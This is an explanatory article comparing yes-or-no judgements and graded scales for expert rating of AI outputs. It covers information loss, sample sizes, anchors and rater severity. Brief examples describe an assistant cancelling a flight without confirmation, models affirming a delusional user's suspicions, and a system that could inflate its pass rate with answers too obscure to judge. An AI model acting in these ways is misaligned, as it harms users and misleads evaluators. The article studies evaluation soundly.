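# Yes-or-no judgements and graded scales in expert evaluation of AI model outputs

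## What experts are asked when they rate a model's output

In expert evaluation of AI outputs, people with professional knowledge, such as physicians or lawyers, judge what an AI model has written. An *output* is a text that a model produced in answer to a request, and a *property* is the quality being judged, such as helpfulness or conciseness. Whoever runs the evaluation might ask the expert to answer yes or no, give a mark from 1 to 5, or pick the best of several outputs. The same opinion is recorded as a different kind of data in each format.

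Language models now do much of this judging. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 on natural language generation (NLG, the production of text by machine). Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a language model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, and 43% used human raters. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the automated judge's ratings with people's. Yang and colleagues also found that automated judges tracked human ratings of overall quality but diverged sharply from them on narrower properties such as fluency. Researchers therefore still need human ratings, both to measure outputs directly and to check when automated judges are reliable.

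Expert raters are scarce and expensive, and many properties of a model's output can be judged without them. Any competent reader can say whether a paragraph is grammatical, for example. Experts are worth hiring when other readers would mistake a bad answer for a good one.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a patient asks a model how much paracetamol an adult can take for a headache. The model produces three answers, and a physician judges them.

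- **Answer A** gives the correct dose and the daily limit and warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. It then continues for six paragraphs about how the drug works and how it came to market.
- **Answer B** gives the same dose, limit and warning in three sentences.
- **Answer C** gives the dose and the limit in two sentences and leaves out the warning.

Most patients would think C was as good as B, perhaps slightly better. The physician knows that people accidentally overdose by taking the tablets with a cold remedy, and so notices that C doesn't warn against it.

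### Four ways of asking

The physician could judge the helpfulness of these answers in any of four formats.

| Format | Sample question | What the physician might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary judgement | Is this answer helpful, yes or no? | A yes, B yes, C no |
| Graded scale | How helpful is this answer, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely)? | A 4, B 5, C 2 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two answers is more helpful, A or B? | B |
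| Best-of-three comparison | Which of these three answers is the most helpful? | B |

A binary judgement has two permitted answers, and a graded scale has three or more ordered points. The words in brackets in the graded question are *anchors*, which describe what points on the scale mean. Each rater also has a *threshold*, the level of quality at which their answer changes from no to yes, or from one point to the next. Another physician with a lower threshold might think C just good enough and say yes to all three answers, even if they noticed nothing in the texts that the first physician missed.

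A pairwise comparison may allow ties. When an expert compares three answers, the organiser can ask for the worst as well as the best, and these two choices rank all three. For example, if a physician picks B as best and C as worst, A must be second.

Binary judgements and graded scales are both *absolute ratings*, meaning that the physician judges one output on its own. In a comparison, the physician judges outputs against each other, which does not show whether any of them is good enough. If all three answers had omitted the warning, a comparison would still have produced a winner, while a physician answering a binary question about each could have failed all three. Absolute ratings may not show which output is better, for example when the physician answers yes for both A and B.

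Graded ratings imply a comparison. If A gets 4 and B gets 5, B is rated one point higher. The ratings can't be recovered from the comparison alone, because an expert who prefers B over A might have given B a 5 and A a 4, or B a 2 and A a 1.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether a preference derived from separate ratings matches the one a rater would state directly. They used 720 conversations, each with two possible model responses. In one task, raters scored the quality of each response separately, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). In the other, they saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and said whether the better one was a little or much better. The same people did both tasks on the same material, at different times and with the order reshuffled.

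The preference implied by a rater's separate marks matched the preference that rater stated directly in 60% of cases. The match rises to 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, so most mismatches involved a tie in one task and a preference in the other. The raters were 33 graduate students in computer science, and Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined. Physicians asked a more specific question might well be more consistent. Still, a team that collects ratings and later converts them into preferences will probably get somewhat different data than if it had asked for preferences directly.

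### Likert's scale and the single question

Researchers in this field usually call a graded scale a *Likert scale*, after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert. But the instrument Likert introduced in 1932 consisted of several statements about one subject. People marked how far they agreed with each, from strongly disagree (1) to strongly agree (5), and the researcher used the sum of the marks as the measurement.

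A Likert scale for the helpfulness of a medical answer might contain these four statements:

1. The answer deals with what the patient asked.
2. The patient could act on the answer.
3. The wording suits someone without medical training.
4. The answer leaves out something the patient needs to know.

Agreement with the fourth statement counts against the answer, so the researcher reverses that mark by subtracting it from 6. Totals then run from 4 to 20. For answer C the physician might mark 5, 4, 5 and 5. The last mark becomes 1 after reversal, and the total is 15. (That is a fairly comfortable score for an answer with a dangerous gap in it. A plain sum lets three strengths make up for one serious fault.)

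Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, give two reasons for using several statements instead of one. The response to a single statement contains a lot of measurement error, which tends to average out over several statements. A single statement also often covers only one aspect of a complex attitude. They recommend at least four statements for complex subjects such as trust, though some of the research they review finds that one is enough when the thing being measured is simple and unambiguous. In their own field, human-robot interaction, they found that only 3 of 110 papers had designed a Likert scale correctly and applied proper statistical tests to it. One common mistake was to report a "five-item Likert scale" when the researchers had asked one question with five possible answers.

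The looser usage is now the norm in work on generated text. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) uses "Likert scale" for a single rating from 1 to some maximum, usually 5, and gives the stricter meaning in a footnote. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies, or 56%, rated text on Likert scales. In papers on AI outputs, the term generally means one question with about five ordered answers. Likert's argument about averaging out error does not apply there, because it requires more than one item.

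### What helpfulness and conciseness mean

The property to be rated and the format of the question are separate decisions. An evaluator can ask about helpfulness or conciseness with a yes-or-no question, a scale or a comparison. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) keeps the two decisions apart and shows that naming the property can cause problems before anyone chooses a format. It describes three studies that all reported on "fluency". One gave raters hardly any definition, another meant that sentences were grammatical, and the third meant that they were both grammatical and logically correct. An earlier survey had found more than 200 names for properties in use, but only 71 properties that differed in substance.

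*Helpfulness* is how well an output serves the need behind the request. To rate it, an expert has to weigh whether the content is correct, whether anything important is missing, and whether this particular reader can use it. Part of helpfulness is what Belz and colleagues call informativeness, which in their account can mean either density (conveying a lot in few words) or sufficiency (containing the right amount of information for the situation). Answer B is both dense and sufficient, C is only dense, and A is sufficient but far from dense. Two physicians who agree on all of this could still rate A's helpfulness differently if one of them worries that the patient will stop reading before the warning.

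*Conciseness* is how closely the length of an output fits what the reader needs, so an answer can be too long or too short. Belz and colleagues class output length as a feature that is sometimes better when greater and sometimes when smaller. They treat redundancy separately, as something an output should always have less of. Their example of needless detail is a sentence in which people close a door "using the doorhandle which was affixed to the door". Those words can be cut without losing anything the reader needs, but cutting the paracetamol warning would remove important information.

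An evaluator could define conciseness more narrowly, as the absence of wasted words. Answer C would then get full marks for conciseness, and the missing warning would count only against its helpfulness. Either definition works if the raters know which one applies. Otherwise, two physicians who read C the same way can give it opposite marks.

The optimum also affects how a scale should be laid out. One option is to put the best point in the middle, with 1 for much too short, 3 for about right and 5 for much too long. A might then get 5, B 3 and C 2. Averages on such a scale can mislead, because a model that wrote half its answers much too short and half much too long would have a mean of 3, the same as a model that got the length right every time. A scale from "poor fit" to "ideal fit" avoids this, but A and C would both score near the bottom, and their marks would no longer show which was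 too long and which was too short.

### What published studies report

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, surveyed what researchers ask of human raters and how much of this they report. They began with 9,172 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. Language models narrowed these to 1,891 that appeared to study long-form text generation and to use human evaluation. Five people reviewed a sample of 356, dropped 72 that did not qualify, and coded the remaining 284 by hand. A language model coded the papers outside the sample. The full coding list had 37 questions, 20 of them about details another researcher would want when repeating the study.

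The coders gave credit for any mention of a detail, however thin, yet the median paper reported only 7 of the 20 details. Of the hand-coded papers, 98% named the properties that raters judged, but only 52% included the instructions or guidelines for judging them. The same share gave some reason for choosing those properties or that way of evaluating. Fewer than half (46%) reported how much the raters agreed. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many judgements a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The number of rated items ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170, and the typical study had three raters.

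The missing guidelines are probably the most serious of these gaps for anyone who relies on expert ratings. If a paper reports that physicians found 80% of a model's answers helpful, a reader without the guidelines cannot tell whether an answer like C was among the 80%. Readers also learn little from the word "expert", since Mei and colleagues accepted the papers' own descriptions of their raters. Among papers that gave any details about their raters, half reported using domain experts and 31% reported using students.

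Binary judgements appeared in 26% of papers, pairwise comparisons and Likert scales in 22% each, numeric scales in 21%, sorting into categories in 13% and ranking in 3%. Binary judgements rank first partly because Mei and colleagues split graded scales into two formats, counting a scale as "Likert" if its points had verbal anchors and as "numeric" if raters gave a bare number, say from 0 to 100. A paper could use more than one format, so the Likert and numeric shares can't simply be added, but all six shares sum to only 107%, which suggests that the overlap was small. Graded scales taken together were therefore probably the most common format, at near 40% of papers.

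These shares come only from the hand-coded papers because the language model agreed with the human coders about the format in just 34% of test papers, far below the 75% that Mei and colleagues required before reporting its results. The human coding is also somewhat noisy. At the end of their training, the three contributing coders matched the two lead coders on 81% of yes-or-no questions but only 69% of questions that required one choice from several options. A gap of a few points between formats is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

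## What a yes-or-no judgement makes clear and what it discards

A physician who answers yes or no to "Is this answer helpful?" first forms an impression of how good the answer is, then compares that impression with their threshold for calling an answer helpful. They record which side of the threshold the impression fell on, but not how far from it.

Suppose that impressions were numbers from 0 to 100, and that three physicians had the same impressions of the paracetamol answers but different thresholds. All three put A (complete, but with six paragraphs of padding) at 60, B (complete and short) at 90, and C (short, but without the warning about cold remedies) at 40.

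| Physician's threshold | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | yes | yes | yes |
| 50 | yes | yes | no |
| 70 | no | yes | no |

The three physicians agree entirely about the answers, but their yes-or-no replies match only for B. Someone who saw only the replies might suspect a medical dispute about A and C, when the physicians differ about how good an answer must be to count as helpful. The replies also misrepresent how far apart the answers are. The physician with a threshold of 50 says yes to both A and B, which are 30 points apart, but gives opposite replies for A and C, which are only 20 points apart.

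### The case for pass or fail

Many practitioners still prefer the yes-or-no format. Hamel Husain (2024), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, draws on his work helping more than 30 companies set up evaluations. He advises a team to find the one expert whose judgement matters most, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert marks each output pass or fail, based on whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and writes a critique explaining the verdict. The team later uses the verdicts and critiques to build an automated judge, but most of Husain's reasons for the format concern the human expert.

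Husain favours binary questions mainly because people have to work out what they expect in order to answer them. A team can collect marks from 1 to 5 for months without deciding whether a 3 is acceptable. But an expert who has to pass or fail an answer with no safety warning must decide whether the omission is disqualifying. Husain also argues that teams don't know what to do with a 3 or a 4, whereas they can see what to fix from a fail with a reason attached.

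*AI Evals*, a collection of answers that Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar first published in 2025, adds several complaints about 1-to-5 ratings:

- Different raters draw the line between neighbouring points, such as 3 and 4, in different places.
- Raters often pick the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision.
- Raters lose time debating whether something is a 3 or a 4.
- Graded ratings need larger samples to detect a difference.

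These claims come from consulting and teaching, and neither text gives data for them, but the point about defining "good enough" is still persuasive. If a team has written down what counts as a pass, a pass rate of 70% is the share of answers that were acceptable, which nobody can work out from an average mark of 3.7. A team could get the same benefit from a graded scale by stating that 3 and above is acceptable, but the binary format makes that step harder to skip.

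The argument about the middle of the scale is weaker. A forced choice removes the option of a 3, but the expert may be just as uncertain as before. A physician who can barely decide about answer C still has to choose, and a reluctant no looks the same in the data as a no to an answer that would poison someone.

### What the written critique adds

The critique can record what the verdict leaves out. For the paracetamol answers, a physician might write:

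- **A, pass.** The dose, limit and warning are right. The history of the drug is padding, and some patients may stop reading before the warning.
- **C, fail.** It doesn't mention that cold remedies may contain paracetamol, so a patient could take a double dose without knowing.

From these two notes, the team learns that this physician fails an answer for a dangerous omission but not for padding. A second physician could object to that rule, and discussing it would be more useful than comparing a yes with a no. Husain wants critiques detailed enough for a new employee to understand, and he considers terse critiques a common mistake.

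His own sample critiques show how hard it is to apply a threshold consistently. In one, an assistant cancels a user's flight without asking for confirmation. He calls this a "critical oversight" but passes the output because the assistant did what the user asked. In another, a user wants help with a billing statement, and the assistant asks for an account number and full name without first verifying the user's identity securely. He again describes a "critical oversight", but fails the output. There may be a good reason for the difference, since the first user got what they wanted and the second hadn't yet. But a new rater would struggle to infer that rule from the examples, and might reasonably think that cancelling the wrong flight does more harm than asking for an account number.

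Thresholds also move as reviewers see more outputs and change their idea of a good one. Husain and Shankar warn of this "criteria drift" and advise against writing a detailed rubric before looking at any examples. Drift is a sign of progress for a team that is still learning how its product fails, but it can bias a comparison between two systems. If a physician judges all of system 1's outputs in the first week and all of system 2's in the second, system 2 will look worse if the physician has become stricter. Mixing the outputs in random order spreads the drift over both systems. If each physician also judges equal numbers from each system, a strict physician won't lower one system's results more than the other's.

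Husain mostly avoids disagreement between experts by relying on a single expert. That suits a company that needs one standard for its product, but it doesn't show whether other physicians would accept that standard. In an interview with the newsletter *Behind the Craft*, he also recommended evaluating specific product problems instead of generic criteria such as helpfulness. Even with a yes-or-no format, "Is this answer helpful?" leaves each rater to decide what helpfulness requires. A more specific question, such as "Could a patient safely act on this answer without further advice?", defines the threshold for a yes.

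### A pilot study that settled on yes or no

Some properties may suit a binary question because people already think of them as present or absent. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found this with "reasonableness", or whether a reply sensibly continues a conversation. They hired professional writers to compose dialogues, had language models write the next turn at each point, and asked five people to judge each generated turn. The judges rated how closely its content matched the human writer's version on a five-point scale. They rated style on a three-point scale because participants in a pilot had found five points confusing.

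Subasic and colleagues tried non-binary ratings and pairwise comparisons of reasonableness before choosing yes or no. The judges struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The researchers concluded that people see reasonableness as something a reply either has or lacks, and that forcing a comparison adds noise and lowers agreement. They don't report figures for the rejected formats, so it's unclear how much worse those were. The judges were paid annotators, not specialists in the subjects of the conversations.

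The chosen format had a different problem, because nearly everything passed. Every model scored well above 80% of the maximum for reasonableness, apart from a baseline that produced random replies. (A no counted as 1 and a yes as 5, so a score of 80% corresponds to a pass rate of 75%.) The researchers used the label mainly as a sanity check and left it out of most of their analysis. A binary question can match how people think about a property and still be of little use for comparing good models.

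The instructions also grouped different faults under one answer. A judge could mark a reply unreasonable because it was far too wordy, was rude, or added nothing helpful. A developer would fix wordiness by cutting text and unhelpfulness by adding useful content, but both faults are recorded as no. Husain's written critique would have shown which fault the judge found.

### How much information a yes or no keeps

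The information lost by leaving out the distance from the threshold can be calculated, given an assumption about how impressions vary. They are usually assumed to follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which most outputs lie near the average and few lie far from it. The average impression is written μ, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is written σ. An evaluator wants to estimate μ from n judgements.

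1. If experts could report their impressions exactly, the average of n reports would estimate μ with a variance (squared error, on average) of σ²/n.
2. With yes or no, the evaluator has only the pass rate. If the threshold is at the median, half the outputs pass, and the variance of the pass rate is ½ × ½ / n, or 1/(4n).
3. To get from the pass rate to μ, the evaluator needs to know how fast the pass rate rises as μ rises. That speed is the height of the bell curve at the threshold. At the median it is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ.
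4. Dividing the variance in step 2 by the square of that height gives the variance of the estimate of μ, which is πσ²/(2n).
5. The exact reports had a variance of σ²/n. Dividing σ²/n by πσ²/(2n) gives 2/π, or about 0.64.

A yes-or-no judgement with the threshold at the median keeps about 64% of the information, so 100 such judgements estimate the average about as precisely as 64 exact reports would.

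The best threshold is the median. For any other pass rate p, the share kept is h²/(p(1−p)), where h is the height of the curve at the threshold when σ is 1. If 90% of outputs pass, h is about 0.175 and the share falls to 34%. Most of the judgements are yeses that the evaluator could have predicted, and nearly all the information comes from the few noes. The models in the reasonableness study had pass rates in this range. As models improve, a fixed threshold becomes less informative, even if the experts judge just as carefully.

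Adding points to the scale recovers much of the lost information. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984) report in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power* that the statistician David Cox worked out in 1957 how much information survives when a normal variable is grouped. *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, by Max, tabulates the best cut points for the same problem in engineers' work, rounding a signal to a few levels. With the best cut points, a three-point scale keeps about 81% of the information and a five-point scale about 92%. The three-point scale then gives 27% of outputs the lowest mark, 46% the middle one and 27% the highest. The five-point scale splits them into about 11%, 24%, 30%, 24% and 11%.

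Real raters use the points of a scale unevenly, so these are upper limits. Even so, the loss from crowding in the middle may be smaller than Husain's warning suggests. Suppose experts gave the midpoint to 80% of outputs, one lower mark to 10% and one higher mark to 10%. If those marks reflected real differences in their impressions, the scale would keep about 62% of the information, almost as much as a yes-or-no judgement at the ideal threshold. The loss would be greater if experts chose the midpoint to avoid thinking about the answer.

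### What statisticians say about cutting a scale in two

For decades, statisticians have criticised dichotomising, or turning a graded measurement into two categories. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (2006), Altman and Royston accept that labels such as "hypertensive" help doctors treat patients, but they argue that this simplicity has drawbacks in research. They generally prefer several categories to two. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues made a similar case to psychologists in 2002, listing lost information about individual differences among the consequences.

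Clinical trials give a sense of how much this loss of information matters in practice. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (van Zwet, 2026) describes a study of 21,435 randomised trials by Erik van Zwet, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. About two-thirds of the trials had a binary outcome and the rest a numerical one. The binary trials had larger samples on average, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The researchers concluded that trials with binary outcomes add participants to compensate, but not enough. The two groups of trials may differ in other ways, since some outcomes, such as death, cannot be measured more finely.

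Judgements don't have to be yes or no just because the final decision is, though people often defend dichotomising on those grounds. A commenter on van Zwet's post replied that a track coach either selects a runner or doesn't, but still uses a stopwatch that shows seconds instead of "fast" and "slow". Similarly, a hospital has to decide whether to use an AI model, but the physicians who rate it don't have to answer yes or no.

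The analogy with a stopwatch is imperfect because physicians have no comparably reliable instrument for measuring helpfulness. Researchers who dichotomise blood pressure discard measurements they already have, whereas an evaluator who asks a physician for a mark from 1 to 5 is hoping that the physician can reliably distinguish five levels of helpfulness. If the physician can't, some of the apparent detail in the marks is noise.

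### How many outputs a comparison needs

Suppose the outputs of system 2 are better than those of system 1 by 0.3 standard deviations on average. An evaluator wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and uses the usual 5% limit for false alarms. On a very fine scale, the number of outputs needed from each system is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 174

where 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. Each output gets one rating.

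Now suppose the experts answer yes or no, and 70% of system 1's outputs pass. Moving the bell curve up by 0.3 standard deviations raises the pass rate to 79.5%. *Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference* (2025) sets out a standard formula for comparing two proportions, from a textbook by Fleiss and colleagues. For groups of equal size it becomes

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1−m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₂−p₁)²

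where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and m is their average. With 0.70 and 0.795 the result is about 326, nearly twice as many outputs as on the fine scale. The table gives the number for other formats and thresholds, always for the same gap in quality.

| Format | Outputs needed per system |
|---|---|
| Very fine scale | 174 |
| Five points, ideally placed | 190 |
| Three points, ideally placed | 215 |
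| Yes or no, pass rates 44% and 56% | 275 |
| Yes or no, pass rates 70% and 79.5% | 326 |
| Yes or no, pass rates 90% and 94.3% | 609 |

The last three rows also show that the gap between pass rates depends on the threshold. The same improvement is 12 points at one threshold and about 4 at another. A reader who saw only "94%, up from 90%" could easily dismiss a difference that a stricter threshold would have made obvious.

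Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure when checking an automated judge. That may be enough for this purpose, but it is a small sample for comparing systems. With 150 outputs from each system and pass rates of 70% and 79.5%, an evaluator would detect the gap about 48% of the time. With a fine scale, the evaluator would detect it about 74% of the time.

### When a graded scale could need more outputs

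These numbers contradict the claim in *AI Evals* that graded ratings need larger samples. If experts have the same impressions in both formats and report them equally well, graded ratings need fewer outputs. Husain and Shankar could still be right in several situations.

One of them, suggested by their complaint about neighbouring points, is that experts might agree on the border between pass and fail but place the border between 3 and 4 almost anywhere. The graded marks would then contain noise that the yes-or-no answers lack. In the example with pass rates of 70% and 79.5%, this noise would have to increase the variance of the marks by about 70% before an ideal five-point scale lost its advantage. That is a large increase, but vague anchors could conceivably produce it.

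Experts might also be reliable at only one end of the scale. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* examines this for a clinical scale that measures how well patients respond to lithium. In simulated data, the full scale had more statistical power than scores split into two categories when raters were equally reliable at both ends. When they were reliable at only one end, a split near one end of the scale had more power than either the full scale or a split at the median. Ratings of medical answers could plausibly work this way. Physicians may agree about which answers are dangerous but rate the safe ones differently because they prefer different styles. A yes-or-no question about danger would then keep the part of their ratings that is reliable.

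The systems might differ in consistency but not in average quality. In an example adapted from another commenter on van Zwet's post, two systems have the same average, but the impressions of one are twice as spread out. If the threshold is half a standard deviation below the average (measured on the steadier system), 69% of the steady system's outputs pass and only 60% of the erratic system's. A comparison of average marks would show no difference. If the systems are medical assistants, the hospital needs to know about the extra failures. An evaluator with graded ratings could also find them by counting the marks below an acceptable level.

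Finally, some questions have only two possible answers. Answer C either contains the warning or it doesn't, so a mark from 1 to 5 would add nothing. Yes-or-no judgements could also be better if experts can judge enough extra outputs in the time they save. In the main example, they would need to make about 17 yes-or-no judgements in the time it takes to rate 10 outputs on a five-point scale.

An evaluator who wants both a pass rate and a finer measurement can use a graded scale on which a stated point means "acceptable", then convert the grades into passes and fails. Yes-or-no judgements can't be converted into grades, because they don't record how good or bad each output was.

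### "Don't know" options

A physician may be unable to answer a yes-or-no question because the model's answer concerns a drug outside their specialty, or because the request leaves out something essential, such as whether the patient has liver disease. In other cases, the physician understands the model's answer but finds it close to the threshold between yes and no.

An organiser should treat a rater's inability to judge differently from a borderline answer. A rater who says "I don't know enough to judge this" or "the request doesn't give enough information" is not describing a level of quality, and is guessing if forced to choose yes or no. A borderline answer has a level of quality near the threshold, so raters who ask for a "partly true" option want another point on the scale. A "don't know" button would be the wrong place for such answers, and it would also let raters avoid hard decisions,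 which Husain hopes to prevent.

If a graded scale has no "don't know" option, its midpoint tends to serve as one. Subasic and colleagues told judges to give the midpoint, 3, for content when a reply was unreadable. A reply that covered some of the same content could also get a 3, so that score might mean partial overlap or that the judge couldn't read the text.

*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had experts score conversations for skills in conflict resolution and project management, and let them decline to give a score. When the researchers measured agreement, they counted the choice between scoring and declining as a judgement in its own right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.45 and 0.64. If two experts can't agree on whether an output can be scored, the problem probably lies in the question or the material,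 and dropping the unscored cases would hide it.

The evaluator also has to decide how to count "don't know" judgements. Suppose physicians judge 100 answers and record 60 yeses, 20 noes and 20 "don't knows". The pass rate is 75% if the evaluator drops the "don't knows" and 60% if they count as failures. Had the physicians been able to settle all 20, the pass rate would have been between 60% and 80%. A report should give all three counts, particularly when one system receives more "don't knows" than another. If the evaluator drops them, a system could raise its pass rate by writing answers too obscure for physicians to judge.

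A short follow-up question can show whether the evaluator lacked expertise or information. The organiser can send the case to a different specialist if expertise was missing. If information was missing, the organiser may want to consider whether the model should have asked for it before answering.

### Asking whether an answer is concise

Conciseness has two thresholds, one for too short and one for too long. A physician asked "Is this concise?" would say no to a response that is too short and to one that is too long, so a developer couldn't tell from a no whether to add or cut text.

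A single yes-or-no question can also miss a real change in length. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are too short, 80% are about right and 10% are too long. A new version's answers are longer by 0.3 standard deviations on average. The share that are too long rises to 16%, and the share that are too short falls to 6%. These changes almost cancel out, so an evaluator who asked only whether each answer was about the right length would see yes judgements fall only from 80% to 78%.

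One solution is a single question with three options: too short, about right or too long. This works if the organiser cares about total length, since an answer can't be longer and shorter than it should be at once. Two separate questions, "Is it too long?" and "Is it too short?", allow a physician to say yes to both. That sounds contradictory, but it can be a sensible reply to an answer that spends six paragraphs on the history of paracetamol and never mentions cold remedies. If the organiser wants to catch such answers, it's clearer to ask about content directly:

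- Does the answer contain anything that this patient could do without?
- Does the answer leave out anything that this patient needs?

The second question overlaps with helpfulness. If the evaluator adds a conciseness score to a helpfulness score, the missing warning will count against C twice. An organiser can avoid this by using the narrower definition of conciseness and asking only the first question.

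## How raters use the points of a graded scale

With a mark from 1 to 5, a physician can record how good an answer is as well as whether it is good enough, so a partly right answer can get partial credit. A scale can also show gradual progress. If a developer trims the padding from a hundred answers that are correct and complete but far too long, the pass rate stays the same, but some of the marks rise from 4 to 5.

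A five-point scale with ideally placed points keeps about 92% of the information in an expert's impression, compared with 64% for a yes-or-no judgement. How raters use the points determines how much of that gain remains.

### From impression to mark

A rater needs one threshold to answer a yes-or-no question and four to use a five-point scale, one between each pair of neighbouring points. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a standard statistical model of this process, a many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of summaries by people and by language models:

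log [P(c+1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here P(c) is the probability that a rater gives mark c, θ is the quality of the output, and ρ is the rater's severity. δ is how hard it is to get high marks on the property being rated, and τ_c is the threshold between marks c and c+1.

Suppose answer A has a quality of 1, the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5, and δ is 0. For a physician of average severity (ρ = 0), the right-hand side of the equation is 0.5, so a score of 4 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 3. For a stricter physician (ρ = 1), it is −0.5, so a 3 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 4.

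Researchers can estimate each rater's severity and correct for it by fitting the model to a full set of ratings. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted such models to hate-speech ratings by nine language models. They found that the language models differed from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale, and that standard evaluation practice would largely have hidden these differences.

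The equation makes two strong assumptions. The first is that each rater has a single level of severity, so a strict physician is equally strict about everything. The second is that each output has a single level of quality, so an answer that does well on one property should do well on the others. Answer C violates the second assumption because it is concise but omits a vital warning.

### Writing the anchors

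In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two people rated the quality of 300 machine-written passages. A 5 meant a passage was "exceptionally clear, coherent, and well-structured", and a 4 meant it was clear and well organised with few errors. The border between a 4 and a 5 depends on what each rater finds exceptional.

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) defined the points by things a rater can look for. Language models translated English sentences into another language and back, and raters marked how much of the meaning remained. A 4 meant a minor loss of detail or nuance. A 3 meant that the core remained but a substantive part, such as a quantity, was missing or altered. For most sentences, the researchers also wrote out the meaning that had to be kept, and for the hardest ones they wrote sample translations that deserved a 5, a 3 and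 a 1.

Three professional linguists, each with more than ten years' experience, independently marked 300 of these translations. Any two of them gave the same mark 51% of the time and came within one point of each other 79% of the time, well above the 20% and 52% expected if they had chosen marks at random. But even with careful anchors and a fairly narrow question, they differed by two or more points in about a fifth of cases.

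The two raters of machine-written passages came within one point of each other slightly more often, in 82.7% of cases. This is poor evidence for vaguer anchors, because Burkert and colleagues sampled equal numbers of good and bad translations, which leaves more room for large disagreements. Two raters who chose at random among the same three neighbouring points would still be within one point of each other 78% of the time.

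Anchors for the helpfulness of answers about medicines might look like this:

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct and complete, and the patient could act on it at once | Answer B |
| 4 | Correct and complete, but the patient has to search for the important parts | Answer A |
| 3 | Safe to follow, but the patient would have to look up a useful detail | Dose, limit and warning, but nothing about taking the tablets with food |
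| 2 | Right as far as it goes, but without something the patient needs to stay safe | Answer C |
| 1 | Contains an error that could harm the patient, or doesn't answer the question | Twice the correct daily limit |

A conciseness scale with its best point in the middle might have these anchors:

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Much too short: the patient would have to ask again | "Follow the instructions on the packet" |
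| −1 | Slightly too short: another sentence would meet the need | Answer C |
| 0 | About right: nothing to cut or add | Answer B |
| +1 | Slightly too long: a sentence or two could go | Answer B plus two sentences on the drug's history |
| +2 | Much too long: the padding hides what the patient needs | Answer A |

The sign of a mark shows the direction of the answer's error. Positive and negative marks cancel out in an average, so the organiser should report either the share of outputs at each point or the average distance from 0, ignoring the signs.

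### Crowding in the middle and at the top

Raters who want to avoid a decision can hide in the middle of a scale, as Husain and Shankar complain. Marks may also pile up at the top because the outputs are good. In an early version of M-GATE, four strong models all averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. (These marks came from automated judges, but human raters would face the same problem with outputs that nearly all deserve a 4 or a 5.)

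Burkert and colleagues responded by making the test harder. They tried 133 new sentences and swapped in 22, but the four models still scored between 4.33 and 4.51. When they counted only the lowest-scoring half of the sentences, the range widened to 3.96–4.22. An evaluator who can't choose harder requests could instead add a point near the top of the scale, where it would separate more outputs than one at the bottom.

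Marks sometimes crowd onto one point of a scale because raters are careless. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had 15 people mark answers to Korean questions from 1 to 5 and justify their marks, with a rubric and a model answer for each question. Two raters gave marks within one point of each other in 84% of cases but were more than two points apart in 8%. The large gaps often came from raters who had given many answers the same mark after a very brief look. The researchers dropped every answer on which the marks differed by more than one point, which removes careless ratings but also answers on which attentive raters disagree.

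Organisers sometimes tell raters to use the full range of the scale. This spreads the marks out, but it can make a mark depend on the rest of the batch. A physician who sees 20 good answers and feels obliged to give some of them a 2 is ranking the answers against each other instead of marking each one against the scale's anchors.

### Strict and generous raters

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 language models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated the replies. On the main scale, a 1 meant the model took the user's suspicions at face value, and a 4 meant it consistently treated them as a mental health problem.

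One student's marks on this scale averaged 2.47, while the other three students' marks averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Those three agreed closely with each other, with a weighted kappa (which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones) of 0.91 to 0.95. Their agreement with the first student was only about 0.7.

The first student was generous on only some properties. He also gave the highest average marks for confidence, emotional support and general information about mental health. But his averages for three other properties were within the range of his colleagues' averages, and a different student gave the highest marks for psychological interpretation. Correcting for severity with a single number per rater would have fixed some of his marks and distorted others.

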